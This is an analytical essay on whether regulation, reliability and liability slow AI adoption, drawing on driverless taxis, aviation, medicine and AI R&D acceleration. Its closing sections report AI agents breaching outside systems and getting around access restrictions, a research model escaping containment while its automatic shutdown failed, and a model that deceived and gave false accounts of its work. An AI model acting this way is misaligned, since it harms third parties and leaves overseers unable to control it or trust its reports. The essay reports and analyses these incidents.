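The DMV was right to act before a worker died. Three Waymos driving into closed lanes together suggest that the rest of the fleet might do the same, and the earlier correction had failed. California doesn't ban everyone else from the freeway when a person makes this mistake, because it suggests little about other drivers. The DMV left Waymo free to operate on city streets, where the evidence is much stronger.

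### How Cruise ended

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors (GM), lost far more after a single accident. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged what had happened, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

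Cruise then lost the regulators' trust. The DMV said the company's first account, including the video it showed, left out the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that connection problems had interrupted the video in some meetings, and that employees who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the company stopped driverless rides nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

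The accident was one of several causes of Cruise's collapse. Cruise had already halved its San Francisco fleet at the DMV's request that August, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. GM also blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, and a profitable business might have survived. But the accident started the collapse, and although engineers could fix the software fault, the way Cruise reported the accident cast doubt on everything else the company said. Outsiders also couldn't easily compare the accident with the rest of Cruise's record. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to police, but it didn't have the mileage data to calculate a rate.

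### Whether to wait for near-perfect cars

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so keeping safer cars off the road also costs lives. Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, modelled this cost in 500 scenarios, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them. If driverless cars went on sale in 2020 when they were 10% safer than people, and improved to 90% safer by 2035, they would save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators made everyone wait until 2040 for cars that were almost perfect, the cars would save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario. (Kalra's spouse ran a driverless-vehicle company, which RAND disclosed and said had no influence on the work.)

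Very little of that gain comes from the first cars. Cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles save about 200 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save about 28,800. The case for starting early therefore depends mainly on whether it makes cars that safe and that common arrive sooner. Kalra and Groves assume it does, because the cars learn from driving and buyers need decades to switch.

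By the same numbers, if an early launch led to a scandal and the loss of public confidence set everything back by a year, the delay would lead to as many deaths as the first cars would prevent in 144 years. Kalra accepts this point, and told RAND that the best time to start is probably when the cars are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. A backlash ended Cruise's service, but Waymo kept operating and grew quickly afterwards, so the most pessimistic version of the argument now looks too strong.

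The objection about bystanders is harder to answer with total deaths. Suppose human drivers would kill 80 people in vehicles and 20 pedestrians, while driverless cars would kill 60 and 30. The driverless cars are 10% safer overall, but pedestrians, who get none of the convenience, are 50% more likely to be killed. They could fairly object to being part of that experiment. If the cars make pedestrians safer too, the objection is much weaker, because pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes suggests that driverless cars now do make pedestrians safer on city streets. Nobody could have known that when the first cars went out without drivers, which is a reason to start with few cars and low speeds.

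In testimony, a RAND researcher proposed a gradual approach of this kind, letting more driverless cars onto the roads as they met increasingly strict safety criteria (RAND, 2018). Waymo has expanded roughly this way, city by city and on streets before freeways, though largely on its own judgement of when it was ready. The argument for early deployment is currently much stronger for Waymo's city service than for a new company with no record, or for Waymo's return to freeways before it has fixed the construction-zone problem.

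### Who is responsible when no one drives

In an ordinary crash, the careless driver is liable and the driver's insurer usually pays. With a driverless taxi, the claim goes to the company. Waymo both develops the software and runs the service, so an injured person at least knows whom to sue. Reimer notes that people also help the cars remotely, but if a remote helper gives bad advice, the company is generally liable for that too.

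Responsibility is less clear when a person is supposed to supervise the car. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, while the safety driver was looking away. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In 2025 a Florida jury held a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which requires the driver to stay alert. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

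Traffic law needed changing too, because police had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a notice of a violation to the company instead. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can use it when deciding whether to restrict a permit.

Privately owned driverless cars will be more difficult, because the owner, the car maker and the software supplier could all blame one another. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 deals with this by making an authorised company answerable for how each self-driving car drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is in control, but becomes responsible again if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in time.

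## Whether these brakes make the arrival of AI gradual

Britain wrote its law on self-driving cars before people could buy one, but most other uses of AI began without special rules. A chatbot that drafts letters needs no permit, and nobody counts its errors per million letters. Aircraft, medicines and cars are therefore a better guide to uses of AI like driving than to uses like drafting letters.

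### General-purpose AI beside the older technologies

General-purpose AI means models such as Claude and GPT, which people use for many kinds of work.

| | Who bears the harm | How visible a failure is | Approval before use | How fast the product changes | Time from first working to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Passengers and crew | Very visible | Yes, in the US since 1926 | A type flies for decades | About 55 years (1903 to the late 1950s, when most Atlantic travellers flew) |
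| Medicines | Patients | Hard to see if harm is rare or delayed | Yes, in the US since 1938 | A given drug stays the same | Often 10 years or more for each drug |
| Cars | People in cars, pedestrians | Visible, but scattered | No | New models every few years | 37 years (1886 to 1923), with no wait for proof of safety |
| Driverless taxis | Passengers, other road users | Visible, and easy to blame on one company | Permits in California | Frequent software updates | 11 years (2009 to 2020), and still only in some cities |
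| General-purpose AI | The user, a customer or a stranger | Anything from obvious to undetectable | Rarely | New models every few months | Almost none for chat, about 18 months for Claude Code, not yet for most prescribing |

The last column is rough because it depends on the dates chosen. Ending the airliner count at the first federal licences gives 23 years instead of 55. Cars took decades to spread mainly because few people could afford one. The figure for Claude Code runs from Anthropic's preview in February 2025 to August 2026, when the company by default stopped asking many subscribers to approve each command. An automated check still supervises the agent.

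AI is most like aircraft and medicines in uses where a mistake can injure someone and the harm takes time to appear. A screening programme needs two years to count the cancers an AI missed, even if the AI improves tenfold in that time.

The comparison is weaker for ordinary office work, partly because software spreads without new hardware. Manufacturers had to build each of the more than 15 million cars that Americans came to own. A firm that already uses an AI agent for advice can let it act by changing a setting, and a developer can change the default for a large share of its customers in a day. Firms still have to rearrange their work, as factories did for electric motors, but an agent that uses the same email and files as an employee probably requires less rearranging.

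Most uses of AI, such as answering customers or writing code, also need no regulator's approval, and regulators and courts usually step in only after something goes wrong. People adopted early cars in a similar way, for their immediate benefits and while they were still very dangerous.

One model's errors can also repeat wherever people use it. Every pill of the painkiller Vioxx carried the same risk too, but a drug goes to people with particular complaints, while hospitals, airlines and law firms may all use the same model. If an update made it misread dates written with the day first, customers could get wrong flights and lawyers could miss deadlines in the same week. The developer could also correct every copy quickly, but before then many firms might stop using the model on the same day, much as airlines grounded the 737 MAX. Use can therefore fall suddenly as well as rise suddenly.

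### How well the four premises hold up

The case for a gradual arrival starts from the premise that many tasks tolerate few errors. This is true, but the acceptable error rate often depends on how well people do the task, which varies a lot. An AI would have to be extremely good to replace airline crews, who rarely make fatal mistakes. But it could make many mistakes and still improve on the work of court staff who have four minutes per case and miss serious defects.

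The premise that reliability improves more slowly than capability is less secure. It fits the hardest work a model can manage, but a model may become dependable on a task that stays the same. In early 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tentatively considered only two of their twelve reliability metrics solved. They don't know whether general methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computing time per answer, will improve the other ten together. Progress will probably be slower if developers have to work on each part of reliability separately.

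Some work has become easy to check, contrary to the third premise. Lean can check a long proof, and Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But someone experienced still has to review a hospital's plan for its wards. The premise therefore holds for much professional work but fails for a growing share of programming and mathematics.

Law does adjust at human speed, as the fourth premise says. Some EU countries, for example, are late with the new product liability rules. Trust can move faster, because a developer's default setting often determines how much people rely on an agent before they have thought about it.

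All four premises hold fairly well in prescribing and cancer screening, and much less well in programming. This difference supports a gradual arrival overall, since AI can spread through programming before it spreads through medicine. But it gives no reason to expect gradual change within programming.

### The case for decades

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan repeats the forecast from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI will arrive over decades. Much of the evidence for it comes from safety-critical work. Narayanan and Kapoor had collected about 50 cases in which machine learning informed decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple regression, a decades-old statistical method, and none used the kind of network behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety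 is a major reason, because testers struggle to foresee how a complicated model will behave in every setting.

Prospect takes several examples from Narayanan and Kapoor's work, including hospital software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A tool made by Epic, the medical-records software company, had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In 2021 Wong and colleagues checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was right. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its "predictions" came after a doctor had begun treatment.

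The sepsis tool shows why a hospital should test software on its own patients before relying on it. The other 50 or so uses are weaker evidence for slow adoption, because complicated models are often hardly better than regression at predicting people's futures. An agency that kept the old method may have lost very little. A hospital loses far more by turning down a system that diagnoses much better than its doctors, so it has a stronger reason to adopt it quickly.

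Recent approvals also suggest that "decades" may be too long an estimate for some medical work. Vara got permission for its software to clear mammograms by itself about 14 years after a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, though hospitals may take years more to adopt it widely.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against judging their thesis by a single product. They call it strange that some readers moved closer to the thesis after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, since one release is weak evidence about the long run. The same caution should apply to an impressive release.

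Revenue over several years is a better test. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about fifteenfold over the two years. When Todd wrote in 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Such fast growth in customer spending makes it hard to believe that strong brakes are holding back AI in general. But all of this revenue could come from programmers and office workers, and the brakes could still be strong in places like hospitals.

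The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI is now speeding up its own development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if this speed-up compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that hospitals would still have to wait for trial results and courts for new laws. That answer is good for treatments whose effects take years to appear, but much weaker for office work, where a far better system could check its own output against records, explain it clearly and adapt to the way a firm already works.

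### Smooth in total, sudden in one field

Tasks tolerate different error rates, so an improving AI becomes good enough for them at different times. Suppose a group of tasks has break-even error rates between 10% and 0.001%, with the same number of tasks in each tenfold range. If the AI's error rate starts at 10% and falls tenfold each year, it becomes good enough for another quarter of the tasks each year and for all of them after four years.

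Now take one kind of task, such as handling refunds at many similar airlines, with break-even rates between 1.5% and 1%. An AI improving at the same rate gets through that range in about two months. METR's trend implied a tenfold fall in failures every 12 or 20 months, depending on the curve, and faster progress would shorten both periods:

| Time for failures to fall tenfold | Time to cover the varied tasks | Time to cover the airline refunds |
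|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 6 years 8 months | About 3.5 months |
| 12 months | 4 years | About 2 months |
| 6 months | 2 years | About 1 month |

Firms don't act the moment an AI becomes good enough, so real adoption would be slower and less regular than in the table. But the table shows that differences between tasks make adoption gradual only if they are large compared with the speed of progress. If progress is twice as fast, the same differences spread adoption over half the time.

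Adoption that is gradual nationally may still be sudden for the people affected. If 24 occupations switched to AI one after another, each in two months, national statistics would show AI use rising steadily over four years.

In the model of AI chains by Demirer and colleagues, too, individual firms change suddenly while the economy changes gradually. Each firm chooses among a limited number of ways to divide its work between people and AI. Better AI lowers the firm's costs smoothly until another arrangement becomes cheaper, and then the firm reorganises. Small improvements may therefore have little effect for a long time, especially early on. Firms differ, so they reorganise at different times. In practice, though, firms that rent the same AI model and depend on the same insurer may reorganise together.

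Some brakes delay change without making it gradual. A licensing law or an insurer's exclusion can block a use however reliable the AI becomes. Suppose a rule kept AI out of the varied group of tasks for three years while its failures fell tenfold each year. When the rule ended, AI would be reliable enough for three-quarters of the tasks, and firms could start using it for all of those at once. Drug approval has a similar effect.

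Human review can also delay change, letting it build up until the review is relaxed. Claude Code's permission prompts probably had this effect until Anthropic changed the default, which may have reduced the "deployment overhang" the company had described.

A sudden rise in use isn't necessarily dangerous if the AI is good enough, but it leaves less time to discover that it isn't. If a fault harms one customer in 100,000, a firm that starts with 1,000 customers will probably not see it, while one that starts with ten million will harm about 100 people. Expanding in stages helps, as it might have with Vioxx, but the stages have to progress as quickly as the product changes. Doctronic spent at least five months in its first stage in Utah, and a developer may replace its model in that time.

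### Why the brakes are weakest inside AI companies

An AI company that uses its own models for research has little to lose from most errors. A failed experiment usually wastes some computing time, and at the prices used earlier, a task whose errors cost $200 can tolerate an error rate of about 25%. Many results are also cheap to check, because a program can measure whether a change improved a small model. The staff know the model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and a failed experiment doesn't expose them to lawsuits from patients or passengers.

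*My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar case. Often nobody understands well how AI-written code fits into a larger system, which makes some kinds of error more common. But errors in AI research are seldom catastrophic, most experiments are small and self-contained, and AI makes testing cheaper.

The best evidence on how much this matters is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

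The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't assess it.

People who look only at released models may miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation is much harder to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If a company uses its best models internally for months before releasing them, the public gets several months of improvement at once.

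Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling research labour. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each used to account for half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to improve models three times as fast as before for total progress to double.

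Researchers need both labour and computing power to find better methods. If the two matter equally, in a simple model

rate of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the rate with the same computing power therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten by now, because researchers use up the easier discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold gain.

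The staff estimate adds little support, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't make people's estimates of their own speed more accurate.

Whether the acceleration will feed on itself is a separate question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the process into three steps: better models supply more research labour, that labour increases the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. METR's finding convinced Davidson that models now supply much more labour than expected. The finding is also evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power already makes extra labour nearly useless, though the shortage could become serious later. Davidson thinks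 self-sustaining acceleration "could go either way", but expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without it.

If reliability sped up as much as capability, a further speed-up of that size would shorten the four years in the earlier example to between 16 months and two years. METR hasn't shown that reliability would keep pace, since much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. If reliability lags, faster research will mostly add capabilities that firms outside the AI industry can't yet use safely.

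### When AI companies slow themselves down

Internal use can also harm people outside the company. In 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Neither Hugging Face nor the portal's operator had agreed to take part in OpenAI's research. An agent that can reach other people's systems can do far more than $200 of damage, so it would be reckless to accept from it the 25% error rate that is tolerable in a contained experiment.

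OpenAI responded by pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in its safety framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the added safety monitoring increased computing needs during development by 20%, and predicts longer gaps between releases.

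A broader pause followed in September, after an incident showed that detecting a problem does little good unless someone can act on the alert quickly. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an internal research model got out of a restricted environment on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

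OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It also decided to replace the model involved with one from a fresh training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* records that the pause ended on October 1, after 11 days.

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do harder work with less human help. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within its authority and how it described its work to users.

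The cancelled model is a clear case of a system becoming more useful and less reliable at once. Deception makes errors more likely and also creates more work for reviewers, who can use an honest agent's summary to decide what to inspect but have to check everything if the summary may be false.

OpenAI's standard covers internal development as well as public release, according to Jain (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

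This would require evidence earlier than the drug and aircraft rules do, before developers have finished building the product. But for now OpenAI would mostly judge its own evidence, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator. Companies and outsiders can read the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

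The pauses show that developers will accept some delay for safety, but the delays were short. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November, so customers waited only weeks for a newer model.

### Competition and unchecked use

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. Suppose two companies have equally good models and the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If one company pauses for 11 days, the other's models will be able to complete tasks about 7% longer than its own can, and if it pauses for six months, more than three times as long. OpenAI's willingness to lose 11 days is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a six-month delay if its safety tests required one.

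Companies could avoid this problem by slowing down together. Stanciuc reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other industry leaders in calling for slower development. But rivals who agree to restrict output may break competition law, and TechSpot reports that the call has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government could require a slowdown without raising this antitrust problem, though it would also have to consider developers abroad.

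Firms that buy AI face similar pressure when other people bear most of the losses from its errors. If one firm skips a worthwhile check and cuts its prices, its competitors have to skip the check too, find the same saving elsewhere, or lose customers. Competition can then remove a brake without the AI becoming more reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to do the opposite, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. The history of driverless taxis supports their view, since Cruise collapsed while Waymo, which had a much better documented safety record, kept growing. But the Cruise accident was public, and people knew which company to blame.

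Customers can't punish mistakes they don't discover. If an insurer's AI wrongly rejects the claims of a few claimants in every hundred, the insurer may look more efficient than its rivals, and most of those claimants may assume the decision was correct. If several insurers use the same model, its use could grow steadily for years until one audit exposes the fault and they all withdraw it in the same week.
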